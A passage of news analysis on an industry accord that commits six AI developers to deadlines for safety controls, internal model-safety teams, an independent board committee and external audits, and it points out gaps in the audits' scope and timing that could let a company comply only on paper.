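By 31 December each company is also to announce a timetable for technical safety controls and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review its compliance. The committee meeting could be useful, because auditors need to report to someone senior who did not approve the releases they are examining.

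The published deadlines do not specify which decisions or records the auditors will examine, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. Developers outside the six, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, have promised nothing under the accord. For the companies that signed, the scope of the audit will depend largely on the contracts they negotiate with their auditors. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to test one finished model for three weeks, without letting the firm see who approved the release or which tests those people had waived.
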